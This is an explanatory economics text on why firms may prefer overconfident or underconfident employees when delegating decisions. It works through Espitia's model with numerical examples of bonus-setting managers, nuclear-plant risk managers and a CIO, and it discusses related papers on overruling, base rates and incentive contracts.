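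### The best manager for the bonus

A manager with τ = 0.0375 believes his impression is right with probability 0.4375 / 0.5, or 87.5%. He pays 3 after an unfavourable impression and 9 after a favourable one, overpaying by 1 each time. The table compares him with other managers who have the same wishes.

| How often the manager thinks his impression is right | τ | Pays after an unfavourable impression (CEO would pay 2) | Pays after a favourable impression (CEO would pay 8) | CEO's expected loss |
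|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.05 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 18.96 |
| 80% (correct) | 0 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 17.36 |
| 87.5% | 0.0375 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 17.00 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 17.04 |
| 95% | 0.075 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 17.36 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 18.00 |

With more confidence, the manager overpays by 1 instead of 0.4 after a favourable impression, but by 1 instead of 1.6 after an unfavourable one. The CEO gains more from the second change than she loses from the first, because she was losing more after unfavourable impressions to begin with.

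The gain from overconfidence is small. The manager's impression could reduce the CEO's expected loss by 9, from 25 to 16. A well-calibrated manager reduces it by 7.64, and the best overconfident one by 8. The conflict of interest accounts for the 1.36 missing with the well-calibrated manager, and overconfidence can recover at most 0.36 of that. The remaining 1 is the square of the average bias, and to reduce it the CEO would need a manager with different wishes or some other tool, such as pay.

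The CEO's gain leaves the manager worse off, much as the employer's gain left the truck drivers worse off. We can measure the manager's loss against his own wishes, which are to pay 2 after a poor year and 10 after a strong one. If he is well-calibrated, he correctly expects an average loss of 10.24. If he thinks his impression is right 87.5% of the time, he expects a loss of only 7, but his average loss is 10.60. That is 0.36 more than if he were well-calibrated, which is exactly the CEO's gain.

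The firm's gain equals the employee's loss whenever the firm can get its ideal level of confidence. Overconfidence then moves the employee's two actions apart, from the spacing that suits him to the spacing the firm wants, and the penalty for being that distance from the preferred spacing is the same for both. To minimize their combined loss, they would want half as much overconfidence, which here means a manager who thinks his impression is right 83.75% of the time.

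### How much overconfidence is too much

Employers cannot measure confidence to the nearest percentage point, so it matters how close to τ* a candidate has to be. In the two-state model, the part of the firm's loss that confidence affects is

(y(θ₂) − y(θ₁))² × (τ − τ*)² / (p₁p₂).

The firm's loss depends only on the distance between the employee's overconfidence, τ, and the ideal level, τ*. A well-calibrated employee is τ* away from the ideal, and so is an employee with twice the ideal level of overconfidence. Anyone between them is better for the firm than the well-calibrated employee, and anyone beyond 2τ* is worse. In the example, 2τ* is 0.075, so the CEO gains from any manager who thinks his impression is right between 80% and 95% of the time and loses from one who is surer than that. Small departures from the ideal hardly matter. With a manager who thinks he is right 90% of the time,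 her loss is only 0.04 higher than with the best one.

The range is much narrower when the manager's impression is less accurate. Suppose it is right only 60% of the time. The CEO would then pay 4 after an unfavourable impression and 6 after a favourable one. The best manager would still exaggerate the link by a factor of 1.25, but the impression is only 10 percentage points better than a coin toss, so he would believe it is right 62.5% of the time. If he believes it is right more than 65% of the time, he does worse than a well-calibrated manager.

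So ten points of overconfidence can help in one job and hurt in another, even if the manager and the CEO have the same wishes in both. The figures below are the part of the CEO's loss that depends on confidence.

| Impression is right | Well-calibrated manager | Manager who overestimates this by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 80% of the time | 0.36 | 0.04 |

When the manager's impression is weak, the CEO has little reason to want him overconfident. He has learned little and should react only slightly, which is roughly what a well-calibrated manager already does. As the impression becomes more accurate, a well-calibrated manager's reluctance hurts her more and overconfidence can recover more, up to a point. If the impression is right 90% of the time, the best manager for her is completely certain of it, and he saves her 0.64. If it is always right, nobody can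 overrate it, so the gain disappears.

This is a problem for the theory if people tend to be overconfident about the wrong signals. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people revised their beliefs too much in response to weak signals and too little in response to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If an impression that is right four times in five counts as strong, the typical manager would give it too little weight, and his underconfidence would make his reluctance to set low pay more costly. He would be overconfident mainly about weak impressions, where even slight overconfidence is too much.

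Espitia's argument can still hold, because the finding describes people on average and the firm is choosing individuals. The CEO needs only one suitable candidate who treats an 80% impression as an 87.5% one. But the finding does make such candidates harder to find, and it means that a test using a different kind of signal is a poor guide to their behaviour in the job. A candidate who reads too much into a faint clue in an interview exercise may well give too little weight to what they learn from working beside someone for a year.

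### When complete certainty is best

The reluctant manager from the earlier table wants to pay 4 after a poor year and 10 after a strong one. His preferred bonus rises by 6 between the two years, while the CEO's rises by 10. The formula gives τ* = (10/6 − 1) × 0.15 = 0.1, the largest τ possible, so the CEO does best if the manager is convinced that his impressions are always right. He then pays 4 when he thinks the year was poor and 10 when he thinks it was strong, each time 2 more than the CEO would pay given the same impression. The CEO's expected loss is 20, compared with 21.44 if the manager were well-calibrated.

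The manager who is generous to everyone and wants to pay 2 or 12 also costs the CEO 20 when he is well-calibrated. Both managers have an average bias of 2. Once each has the level of confidence that suits his wishes, the CEO has no reason to prefer either.

Some employees react so weakly that even complete certainty does not make them react enough. The third manager from the earlier table dislikes differences in pay and wants to pay 3 after a poor year and 7 after a strong one. For him the formula gives τ* = 0.225, so he would have to believe that his impression is right 125% of the time. Since that is impossible, the CEO does best with a manager of this type who is certain. Her loss then falls from 19.24 to 17, a larger gain than in either of the other examples, even though this manager's average bias is zero.

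Espitia gives a slightly more extreme example with the same states and the same 80% signal. The employee's preferred action is y(θ) = 3 + θ/3, which is 3 in the low state and 6.33 in the high state, so he wants to react to the state only a third as much as the firm does.

| Who decides | Action after the low signal | Action after the high signal | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, without the signal | 5 | 5 | 25 |
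| A well-calibrated employee | 3.67 | 5.67 | 20.11 |
| An employee who is certain of his signal | 3 | 6.33 | 17.89 |
| The firm, if it had the signal | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The formula gives a best confidence level of τ* = 0.3, three times the maximum. The firm would like the employee to choose 1.67 after the low signal and 7.67 after the high one, for a loss of 16.11. But he will never go below 3 or above 6.33, because those are the most extreme actions he would want even if he knew the state for certain.

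A firm can do better with an employee who is certain of his signal, even though the signal is wrong one time in five. After a high signal, his certainty makes him choose 6.33 instead of 5.67. If the signal is wrong and the state is low, this raises the firm's loss from 32.1 to 40.1. But if the signal is right, which happens four times as often, the loss falls from 18.8 to 13.4. On average, certainty reduces the loss after a high signal from 21.4 to 18.8. The extra loss from a wrong signal is small enough for the firm to accept because certainty moves an employee with these preferences only a little further in the wrong direction.

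In this example, the firm should delegate even if its only candidate is well-calibrated. Overconfidence can also determine whether delegating is worthwhile. Suppose a manager in the bonus example is so soft-hearted that he wants to pay 5.5 after a poor year and 10 after a strong one. If he is well-calibrated, he pays 6.4 and 9.1, and the CEO's expected loss is 26.29. She would do better to ignore what he knows and pay everyone 5, for a loss of 25. If he is certain of his impressions, he pays 5.5 and 10, her expected loss is 24.13, and she should let him decide.

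## Does the result hold in general, and which jobs does it single out?

The bonus example has two kinds of year and two kinds of impression, so one number can describe a manager's confidence. Most jobs are more complicated. A year can be poor, average, good or outstanding, and can leave a manager with any of a dozen impressions. Espitia extends the result to any number of states and signals. The firm still wants an employee whose error is the same after every signal, but "overconfident" is harder to define, and the result needs an extra condition.

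### The three parts of the firm's loss

The split of the firm's expected loss into three parts, which the bonus example used, holds for any number of states and signals. If E_g is an average taken with the employee's own beliefs, then his bias after a signal s, meaning his action minus the one the firm would take, is

B(s) = E_g[y(θ) | s] − E[θ | s].

The average of B(s)² is the square of its average plus its variance, so

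expected loss = E[Var(θ | s)] + E[c]² + Var(B(s)).

The employee's beliefs still affect only the last term, which is zero when he errs by E[c] after every signal. The ideal employee therefore acts as if his conflict with the firm were the same in every state, like the manager who adds the same amount to every bonus.

A well-calibrated employee is therefore best if his expected conflict, E[c(θ) | s], is the same after every signal, because he already behaves ideally. Espitia proves in Proposition 2 that this is the only case in which he is best. If the expected conflict is larger after one signal than after another, a slightly miscalibrated employee could choose a slightly lower action after the first and a slightly higher one after the second. If τ is the probability he misplaces, the firm's gain is proportional to τ and its loss to τ², so a small enough error always helps the firm.

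For the manager who wants to pay 2 after a poor year and 10 after a strong one, the CEO's gain is 19.2τ − 256τ². She gains 0.17 if he thinks his impression is right 82% of the time instead of 80%. That is almost half of the 0.36 she would gain from the ideal manager, who thinks it is right 87.5% of the time.

The condition in Proposition 2 is about signals, and a conflict can vary across states without varying across signals. For example, a manager might agree with the CEO about poor and strong years but want to pay 2 too much for an average one. If the probability of an average year is one fifth whatever signal he gets, he overpays by 0.4 every time, and the CEO wants him to be well-calibrated. This can't happen with only two states, because any useful signal then changes the probability of each.

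### What "overconfident" means with many signals

With two states, an overconfident manager thinks his impressions are right more often than they are, but with three or more, he can overrate them in several ways. Suppose the CEO would pay 0, 5 or 10 after a poor, average or strong year, and the manager's impression can be unfavourable, mixed or favourable. The table shows 60 invented subordinates.

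| | Unfavourable impression | Mixed impression | Favourable impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor year | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Average year | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Strong year | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Given these impressions, the CEO would pay 3, 5 and 7. The manager wants to pay 2, 6 and 10 after the three kinds of year. If he is well-calibrated, he pays 4.4, 6 and 7.6, so he overpays by 1.4, 1 and 0.6. The CEO would prefer him to overpay by 1 each time, paying 4, 6 and 8.

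Adam, Ben and Carl all share this manager's preferences, and each pays exactly 4, 6 and 8, though their beliefs about the 60 subordinates differ.

| Number of subordinates with | Truth | Adam | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a poor year and an unfavourable impression (same for strong and favourable) | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| an average year and a mixed impression | 8 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| each near miss, such as a poor year and a mixed impression | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
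| each complete mismatch, such as a poor year and a favourable impression | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a poor year and an impression that is not favourable | 17 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| a year that is not strong and an impression that is not favourable | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 |

Espitia defines overconfidence with a ranking from statistics called the concordance order, which compares how strongly people take high signals to go with high states. To apply it, we choose a cut-off for the state and a cut-off for the signal, and count the cases that are at or below both. An employee with beliefs g is overconfident if he never puts this count below the true one, f, and sometimes puts it above. In symbols, for every pair of cut-offs k and l,

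Σ(i ≤ k) Σ(j ≤ l) g(θᵢ, sⱼ) ≥ Σ(i ≤ k) Σ(j ≤ l) f(θᵢ, sⱼ).

In the example, the relevant counts are in the first row of the table and the last two. The remaining pair of cut-offs, a year that is not strong and an unfavourable impression, gives the same numbers as the fifth row. Adam's counts are all above the true ones and Ben's are all at least equal to them, so both men are overconfident. Carl is not, because he counts 16 subordinates with a poor year and an impression that is not favourable, when there are really 17. He thinks he is hardly ever slightly wrong, but he overestimates how often he is completely wrong.

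A simpler definition would call a person overconfident if he overrates the correlation between his signals and the state. All three men overrate it by the same amount, so this definition would include Carl. The concordance order is stricter, because overrating the correlation is necessary but not sufficient to count as overconfident.

Proposition 3 generalizes the result. It assumes that between any two signals, a well-calibrated employee would change his action by less than the firm would, and that his expected conflict after any signal stays within some distance ᾱ of its average. Under these conditions, at least one of the firm's ideal employees is overconfident, and all the others act just as he does. Carl's case shows why Espitia claims only that they act that way. If the well-calibrated employee would instead change his action by more than the firm, the same holds for underconfidence.

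The limit ᾱ exists because probabilities cannot be negative. The more the conflict varies, the more probability an employee has to move from mismatches to matches before his actions are evenly biased, and eventually the mismatches have no probability left to move. With two states, the result still holds beyond the limit because the firm picks the most overconfident candidate. With more states, Espitia does not say what the firm would choose beyond the limit. Espitia also gives no general figure for ᾱ, which depends on the employee's wishes and the true probabilities.

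The requirement that the employee underreacts between *any* two signals also matters. Suppose a manager wants to pay too much at both ends of the scale, with bonuses of 2, 5 and 12 where the CEO wants 0, 5 and 10. If he is well-calibrated, he pays 4.4 after an unfavourable impression, 6.2 after a mixed one and 8.4 after a favourable one. His bonus rises by 1.8 and then by 2.2, while the bonus the CEO wants rises by 2 each time. She would like him to read too much into the difference between unfavourable and mixed impressions and too little into the difference between mixed and favourable ones, so her ideal manager is neither consistently overconfident nor consistently underconfident.

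### A signal that is either true or noise

A common version of the model avoids these complications because confidence is again a single number, even though the state can take any value in a range. With probability ρ (rho), the signal equals the state. Otherwise it is noise, a random draw from the same distribution as the state. The employee can't tell which he has received. A well-calibrated employee believes the signal is true with probability ρ, and an overconfident one believes this probability is higher.

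Suppose the employee's preferred action is y(θ) = a + bθ. When the signal rises by one unit, the firm wants the action to rise by ρ. The employee raises it by b times the probability he gives to the signal being true. These are equal when he puts this probability at

ρ / b,

or at 1 if ρ / b is more than 1. An employee who wants to move 80% as far as the firm does should therefore rate the reliability of his information 25% too highly. The constant a has no effect, since it only adds the same amount to every action.

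The bonus example is a case of this. An impression that is right four times in five is equivalent to a signal that is true 60% of the time and otherwise a coin toss. The best manager wants to move 80% as far as the CEO, so he should think the signal is true 0.6 / 0.8 = 75% of the time. The coin toss is right in half of the remaining 25%, so he thinks his impression is right 87.5% of the time, as before.

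The model also gives a simple measure of what the right level of confidence is worth. If the firm had the signal and used it well, its expected loss would fall by ρ²Var(θ). A well-calibrated employee responds too little to the signal, so the firm loses ρ²(1 − b)²Var(θ), or a share (1 − b)² of the signal's value. The ideal level of confidence recovers all of this if ρ is no greater than b.

| Employee wants to move, compared with the firm | Ideal employee overrates his information by | Share of the signal's value this recovers |
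|---|---|---|
| 90% as far | 11% | 1% |
| 80% as far | 25% | 4% |
| 50% as far | 100% | 25% |

Overconfidence is worth little to a firm whose employees want to move almost as far as it does. It is worth a good deal if they want to move only half as far, but then they need to believe that their information is twice as reliable as it is.

If the employee's preferred action isn't linear, no level of confidence makes his bias uniform. For example, a manager might agree with the CEO about everyone except the worst performers. Greater confidence makes him harsher with them, but also makes him overreact to everyone else. Espitia shows that overconfidence still helps overall if the employee's preferred action and his conflict with the firm are negatively correlated.

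### Which jobs should attract overconfident people?

Espitia describes a job by how much the firm's best action and the conflict of interest each change with the employee's information. From these two features, Espitia expects people to be more confident in jobs that require frequent adjustment to outside conditions, such as sales, recruiting, marketing, brokerage and public relations, than in jobs built on stability and established procedures, such as auditing, risk management, compliance, IT support and data processing.

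The list of jobs is a prediction, and Espitia offers no data on confidence by occupation. It is a recent addition that does not appear in Espitia's 2024 discussion paper.

The prediction doesn't follow from the propositions alone. Whether a firm wants an overconfident employee depends only on the conflict of interest. If a broker wants to respond to the market exactly as much as his firm does, the firm wants him well-calibrated, however volatile the market is. Espitia argues that underreaction is common because employees prefer a quiet life, face adjustment costs, or are attached to the status quo. If employees in every job wanted to respond 80% as much as their firms do, the ideal broker and the ideal auditor would both overrate their information by 25%.

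The broker's firm would gain more from the right level of confidence, though. Suppose the broker's information typically moves his firm's best action by 10 units (one standard deviation) and the auditor's by 2. The right level of confidence then reduces each firm's loss by 4% of the variance, which is 4% of 100, or 4, for the broker's firm and 4% of 4, or 0.16, for the auditor's. The broker's firm therefore has a reason to look for an overconfident candidate, while the auditor's has almost none.

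Job titles are only a rough guide to this sort of conflict. An auditor who likes the colleagues he audits may be slow to act on signs of trouble, much like the manager who is reluctant to withhold a bonus, and then his firm should want him to be overconfident. A recruiter who gets carried away by impressive candidates may offer them far more than the firm would, and his firm should want him to trust his impressions less. Even if salespeople are more confident than auditors, that may simply be because confident people are more willing to go into sales.

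### How much depends on the assumptions

The result depends heavily on squared losses. Suppose instead that the CEO's and the manager's losses were proportional to the distance between the bonus paid and the one each wanted. With two kinds of year, the manager would then pay the bonus he thought right for the likelier one, which is 2 after an unfavourable impression and 10 after a favourable one. He would do this at any level of confidence, as long as he thought his impression was right more than half the time, so the CEO would gain nothing from an overconfident manager. Similarly, in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fire someone, confidence matters only when it changes the employee's answer.

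If we drop the assumption that both sides agree on base rates, the firm can choose from a wider range of beliefs, and an overconfident employee may no longer be the best choice. In the bonus example, the CEO wants to pay 2 and 8, and the best overconfident manager pays 3 and 9. A manager with the same wishes as the overconfident one would pay 2 and 8 if he were certain that a year was poor after an unfavourable impression, and 75% sure that it was strong after a favourable one. This means believing that only 37.5% of years are strong, when half of them are. This pessimist lowers the CEO's expected loss to 16, the same as if she had his impression and decided herself, while the best overconfident manager lowers it only to 17.

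Espitia excludes him because people learn base rates from experience. That is plausible for bonuses, which a manager sets every year, but not for rare decisions. He and colleagues study a head office that has no reliable idea of which conditions are likely, so it chooses rules that limit how far it can fall short of the best outcome under any of them. In that situation there are no agreed probabilities by which to judge an employee overconfident.

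Different opinions about base rates can also help a firm when there is no conflict over goals. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, by Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies. The right policy is worth 1 to each of them, and the minister can find out which it is at a cost to himself. Suppose the president is 80% sure of one policy and finding out costs 0.3. A minister who shares her opinion would expect to gain only 0.2 from finding out, so he doesn't. A minister who thinks the odds are even would expect to gain 0.5, so he finds out and always chooses correctly. In a fuller version, where ministers can decide how much to learn and about what, the best minister leans the same way as the president but less strongly. Ilinov and colleagues also show that a minister with suitably different preferences could do just as well.

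The firm also has to know what the conflict is. Suppose the CEO believes a manager is reluctant to give low pay, so she hires one who thinks his impressions are right 87.5% of the time, but he turns out to be equally generous to everyone. She loses 0.56, which is more than the 0.36 she hoped to gain. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, she should choose a manager who thinks his impressions are right about 83% of the time. Uncertainty about the conflict therefore lowers the amount of overconfidence she should want, but not to zero.

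A firm might try to learn what kind of employee it has by watching him, but an employee who knows this may change his behaviour. In Baker and Kornhauser's *Delegation without Commitment* (2017), the employee either decides as the firm would or puts too much weight on what only he can see, and the firm doesn't know which. To find out, it gives him extra discretion early on. An employee of the second kind then imitates the first for a while to gain more freedom later, so the firm gets better decisions early but may learn little about him. In Espitia's model the employee decides only once, so he has no reason to pretend.

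The firm in Espitia's model chooses among candidates who all have the same wishes. A well-calibrated candidate who shared the CEO's wishes would reduce her expected loss to 16, and she should prefer him to any overconfident manager. A candidate whose wishes are only slightly closer to hers can be as good for her as one with the ideal level of confidence. The best overconfident manager, who wants to pay €2,000 after a poor year, is no better for her than a well-calibrated one who wants to pay €1,715.

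Confidence matters more when the employee badly underreacts. Take the manager who dislikes differences in pay, and who wants to pay 3 and 7 where the CEO wants 0 and 10. Making him completely certain helps the CEO as much as reducing their disagreement by 44%. A firm should probably consider candidates' wishes first, and their confidence when it can't find people whose wishes are closer to its own. An exception is when the employee has to gather the information, because Ball and Gao show that a firm can then benefit from some disagreement.

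### When the firm can overrule the employee

In Espitia's model, a firm that lets the employee decide also accepts the decision. In practice, bosses often let someone decide but overrule decisions that look wrong. Baker and Kornhauser (2019) study this arrangement in *A Theory of Claim Resolution* and find a different reason for wanting an employee who relies heavily on his own information.

One example in the paper is a chief information officer (CIO) responsible for a company's information security. He might be deciding whether to adopt a new system. His decision depends on two facts, each a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Both he and the CEO can see x, which reflects what other companies in the industry use. Only he can see y, which reflects how capable the company's own IT staff are. The CEO wants the system if x + y is more than 1, and a wrong decision hurts her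 more the further x + y is from 1. She sees x and his decision, which she can reverse. Being overruled hurts his reputation, but she can't commit in advance to when she will overrule him.

The CIO can disagree with her in two ways. He may give the two facts the same relative weight as she does but want to say yes too often, in which case Baker and Kornhauser call him a zealot. Or he may give too much weight to y, the fact only he can see, which they call overconfidence. This isn't quite the same as overprecision, because their overconfident employee may judge correctly how good his information is and still want to decide differently from the firm.

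Suppose that either kind of CIO would disagree with the CEO in one case out of eight. The zealot says yes when x + y is more than 0.866, and the second CIO says yes when y + 0.5x is more than 0.75. The second CIO decides exactly as the CEO would at x = 0.5, where the shared fact is no help to her. He disagrees with her most when x is close to 0 or 1, where she can decide fairly well without him. She accepts all his decisions when x is between 1/6 and 5/6. Outside that range, she sometimes reverses a decision that goes against the shared fact, and this threat makes him move part of the way towards what she wants.

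By their formulas, the CEO's expected loss (multiplied by 1,000) would be 41.7 if she based her decision on x alone.

| | CEO accepts every decision | CEO can reverse decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Zealot | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| CIO who gives too much weight to what only he sees | 10.4 | 4.6 |

If the CEO could not reverse decisions, she would be better off with the zealot. The overweighter's advantage comes entirely from making his worst mistakes where she can catch them. When she can reverse decisions, she would prefer him even to a zealot who disagreed with her slightly less often.

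Baker and Kornhauser describe this as a benefit of mixing the two kinds of bias, but the best employee in their result has only one. He overweights his private fact but says yes exactly as often as the CEO would. Unlike overconfidence in Espitia's model, his bias doesn't offset another bias, and for any given type of bias, the CEO always wants less of it.

The published version, Baker and Kornhauser (2023), in *A Theory of Claim Resolution*, also compares the overconfident employee, who gives too much weight to his private fact, with a timid one, who gives too much weight to the fact that everyone can see. The CEO strictly prefers the overconfident employee, although both would make the same number of errors if she left them alone. A timid employee's decision mostly repeats what she already knows, and she can't make it more informative by threatening to reverse it. Espitia similarly suggests,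 without modelling it, that it may be cheaper to restrain an employee who reacts too much than to push one who is reluctant to act.

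## What does underconfidence cost, and when is it the better choice?

Underconfidence can help a firm when an employee would otherwise react too strongly to what he learns. Espitia gives the example of a nuclear power plant whose director appoints a risk manager. The manager privately receives readings of how safe the plant's operations are and decides how much to do to reduce the chance of an accident. He and the director agree when the risk is high, because neither wants an accident. When the risk is low, he wants less strict precautions than the director does.

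### The manager who relaxes too much

Espitia gives no numbers for this case, but the bonus example is easy to adapt. Suppose safe and dangerous conditions are equally likely, and the manager's reading is right four times in five. The director wants an abatement level of 0 in safe conditions and 10 in dangerous ones. The manager wants −4 and 10, where −4 means less abatement than the director would want even if she knew the plant was safe. The conflict of interest is −4 in safe conditions and 0 in dangerous ones, so his average bias is −2.

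Given the same readings, the director would choose 2 after a reassuring one and 8 after an alarming one. A well-calibrated manager chooses −1.2 and 7.2. He does too little both times, by 3.2 after a reassuring reading but by only 0.8 after an alarming one. His two levels are 8.4 apart, while the director would want them 6 apart.

The formula for the best level of confidence gives τ* = (10/14 − 1) × 0.15, or about −0.043. The director therefore does best with a manager who thinks his readings are right about 71% of the time. This manager chooses 0 and 6, each 2 too low.

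| Who decides | Level after a reassuring reading | Level after an alarming reading | Director's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who is certain of his readings | −4 | 10 | 36 |
| Manager who thinks they are right 90% of the time | −2.6 | 8.6 | 26.76 |
| Well-calibrated manager (80%) | −1.2 | 7.2 | 21.44 |
| Best underconfident manager (71%) | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Manager who ignores his readings | 3 | 3 | 29 |
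| Director, without the readings | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Director, if she had the readings | 2 | 8 | 16 |

With a well-calibrated manager, the conflict of interest adds 5.44 to the director's expected loss, and the right amount of underconfidence removes 1.44 of that. She does better with a manager who thinks his readings are right between 63% and 80% of the time than with a well-calibrated one. Such people should not be hard to find. The truck drivers whom Hoffman and Burks studied gave their own mileage records about half the weight they deserved. A risk manager who did the same with his readings would think they were right 65% of the time, and the director's expected loss would be 20.8.

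But this result fits a nuclear plant poorly. After an alarming reading, the well-calibrated manager already does too little, and the underconfident manager who is best for the director does even less. If conditions are safe, the underconfident manager lowers the director's expected loss from 11.5 to 7.2, mostly because he responds less to false alarms. If they are dangerous, he raises it from 31.4 to 32.8. She gains overall only because, with squared losses, a shortfall in dangerous conditions counts no more than an equal error in safe ones. If errors in dangerous conditions counted more than three times as much, and both managers behaved as before, she would prefer the well-calibrated one. Most directors of nuclear plants probably do weigh them that heavily. The result fits better where the two kinds of error are about equally bad, as with a buyer who cuts orders too far whenever sales look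 weak.

The risk manager doubts his own readings, whereas the less certain minister in the model by Ilinov and colleagues is unsure at the outset which policy is likely to be right. The minister therefore considers more options worth investigating.

### When the firm should decide for itself

The director could also set the abatement level herself. Without the readings she would choose 5 every time, for an expected loss of 25. That is better than delegating to a manager who ignores his readings or is certain of them, but worse than delegating to the well-calibrated manager or the best underconfident one.

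A simple rule tells a firm whether to delegate to its ideal employee. If the firm decides alone, it bears the uncertainty that would remain even with the signal, and it also loses the chance to adjust its action to the signal. With squared losses, the cost of that lost chance is the variance of the action the firm would choose if it had the signal:

loss if the firm decides alone = remaining uncertainty + Var(E[θ | s]).

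The ideal employee errs by the average bias after every signal, so

loss with the ideal employee = remaining uncertainty + (average bias)².

The remaining uncertainty is the same in both cases. The firm should therefore delegate if

(average bias)² ≤ Var(E[θ | s]).

If the director could see the manager's readings, she would choose a level of 2 or 8, typically 3 away from the level she would choose without them. Because his average bias is only 2, she should delegate.

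Espitia's Proposition 5 expresses the same rule as a minimum level of confidence. The firm delegates to the optimal employee if and only if

τ* ≥ p₁p₂ × E[c]² / (|f| × (y(θ₂) − y(θ₁)) × (θ₂ − θ₁)) − |f|.

Espitia concludes that the firm delegates only if the optimal employee is confident enough. Substituting the formula for τ* into this condition cancels the employee's own gap, y(θ₂) − y(θ₁), which appears on both sides, and leaves the plain rule above. A far more excitable risk manager, who wanted −12 in safe conditions and 18 in dangerous ones, would still have an average bias of −2. The ideal manager of this type would think his readings were right only 60% of the time and would choose 0 and 6, as the earlier ideal manager did. The director would be equally willing to delegate to either, although one trusts his readings much less. Whether the firm delegates to an ideal employee depends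 on his average bias and on how useful the signal is, and his confidence is whatever makes him react correctly.

The plain rule holds only if the firm can find an employee with the ideal level of confidence. Espitia's proof assumes this by taking an interior optimum, where τ* lies within the range of possible values. In the two-state model, that is always true when the ideal employee is underconfident, because the formula never requires him to trust his signal less than someone who ignores it. But an ideal overconfident employee may be impossible, because the formula can require him to be more than certain.

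Take a manager in the bonus example who wants to pay 5.8 after a poor year and 10 after a strong one. His average bias is 2.9, and its square, 8.41, is less than 9, so under the plain rule the CEO should delegate. But she would pay 2 and 8, so even if he is certain of his impressions, he overpays by 3.8 and 2, and her expected loss is 25.22. She would do better to pay everyone 5, for an expected loss of 25. When the ideal is out of reach, the CEO has to add the variance of the employee's bias across signals to the squared average bias. Here the variance is 0.81, which brings the total to 9.22. That is more than 9, so she should not delegate.

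### The rule when a signal is either true or noise

The same comparison works when the signal equals the state with probability ρ and is otherwise noise. Let π be the probability the employee gives to the signal being true. After a signal s, he chooses πy(s) + (1 − π)E[y], which is his preferred action if the signal is true, averaged with the action he would take if he knew nothing. Expanding the square gives the firm's expected loss:

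Var(θ) + E[c]² + π²Var(y) − 2πρCov(y, θ).

Var(θ) is the loss if the firm decides alone. The squared average bias is what the employee's wishes add to it, and the last two terms are the effect of his reacting to the signal. For the risk manager, Var(θ) is 25, E[c]² is 4, Var(y) is 49 and Cov(y, θ) is 35. As in the bonus example, ρ is 0.6, so the loss is

29 + 49π² − 42π.

This expression gives the loss for every manager in the table. The loss is 29 if he ignores his readings (π = 0), 21.44 if he is well-calibrated (π = 0.6) and 36 if he is certain (π = 1). It is lowest, at 20, when π is 3/7, which means he thinks the reading is true 43% of the time and therefore right 71% of the time.

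In general, the best π is ρCov(y, θ) / Var(y), provided this is no more than 1. With that value, the firm should delegate if

|average bias| ≤ π × (standard deviation of y).

Espitia's appendix reaches the same condition despite an error in its expression for the firm's payoff. For a well-calibrated employee with no conflict of interest, the expression implies a loss of (1 − ρ)Var(θ), when the correct loss is (1 − ρ²)Var(θ). With the numbers here, that would be 10 instead of 16, but the director could not get below 16 even if she had the readings herself.

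If the employee's preferred action is linear in the state, the condition becomes |average bias| ≤ ρ × (standard deviation of θ). The slope does not affect the condition, just as the employee's own gap did not in the two-state model.

### Why underconfidence and overconfidence are not mirror images

Overconfidence and underconfidence are symmetrical in the formulas, but Espitia points out a practical difference. An employee who ignores his signal always takes the same action, which differs from the firm's own choice by his average bias. The firm's expected loss is Var(θ) + E[c]², compared with Var(θ) if it decides for itself. The firm therefore does better by taking the decision back, unless the average bias is zero, in which case the losses are equal.

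A firm can't replace a confident employee who uses his information by making the decision itself, because it would lose that information. With the manager who wants to pay 2 after a poor year and 10 after a strong one, the CEO's expected loss is 18 if the manager decides and is completely certain of his impressions, 26 if he decides but ignores them, and 25 if she decides alone.

This difference is between people who use their information and people who don't, and it doesn't make every confident employee worth keeping. The CEO should let the bonus manager decide if the manager thinks his impressions are right more than 52% of the time, however confident he is. The plant's director should delegate only if the risk manager puts this figure between 55% and 87%. He already reacts too much, so if he is very sure of himself, she is better off deciding without him. Centralisation can therefore replace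 an overconfident employee who overreacts by nature, but not one who underreacts. Moderate underconfidence is no reason to centralise either, since the best risk manager is underconfident.

All these comparisons assume that the firm can make the decision itself without using any time or attention, which makes centralisation look somewhat more attractive than it is.

### Why a worker who underrates himself costs more to hire

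Underconfidence can also raise a firm's wage bill. Unlike the risk manager, who gives too little weight to his readings, the worker in this case underestimates how much he will produce. If his pay depends on his output, he undervalues the job, and the firm has to offer more to attract him.

Sautmann (2011), in *Contracts for Agents with Biased Beliefs*, works this out for a firm that pays a fixed sum plus a share r of output. Suppose a worker will produce 100 on average but thinks he will produce 80, and he can earn 60 elsewhere. Leaving aside the cost of effort, he accepts only if the fixed sum plus 80r comes to at least 60. His actual average pay is the fixed sum plus 100r, so

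average pay = 60 + r × (actual output − the output he expects).

If he gets half of what he produces, the firm pays him 70 on average to make him think he is earning 60. If he instead thought he would produce 120, it would pay him only 50.

A firm can reduce the extra cost by relying more on fixed pay. A fixed salary, with r at zero, removes it, so the plant's director need not pay extra for a risk manager who also doubts his own ability. But if the job requires effort that the firm cannot see, a smaller share of output gives the worker less reason to work hard. In Sautmann's model, a profit-maximising firm accepts some loss of effort from an underconfident worker to save on wages. It gives an overconfident worker a larger share and gets more effort from him than would be efficient.

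### Sautmann's experiment

Sautmann tested these predictions on 92 people, most of them undergraduates at New York University. They took a ten-question trivia quiz and guessed their scores, earning more for accurate guesses. In each session, she assigned the quarter who had overestimated their scores the most and the quarter who had underestimated them the most to be employees, and kept these two groups separate. Everyone else became an employer. On average, the overconfident employees scored 4.3 and guessed 5.7, while the underconfident ones scored 6.4 and guessed 4.1.

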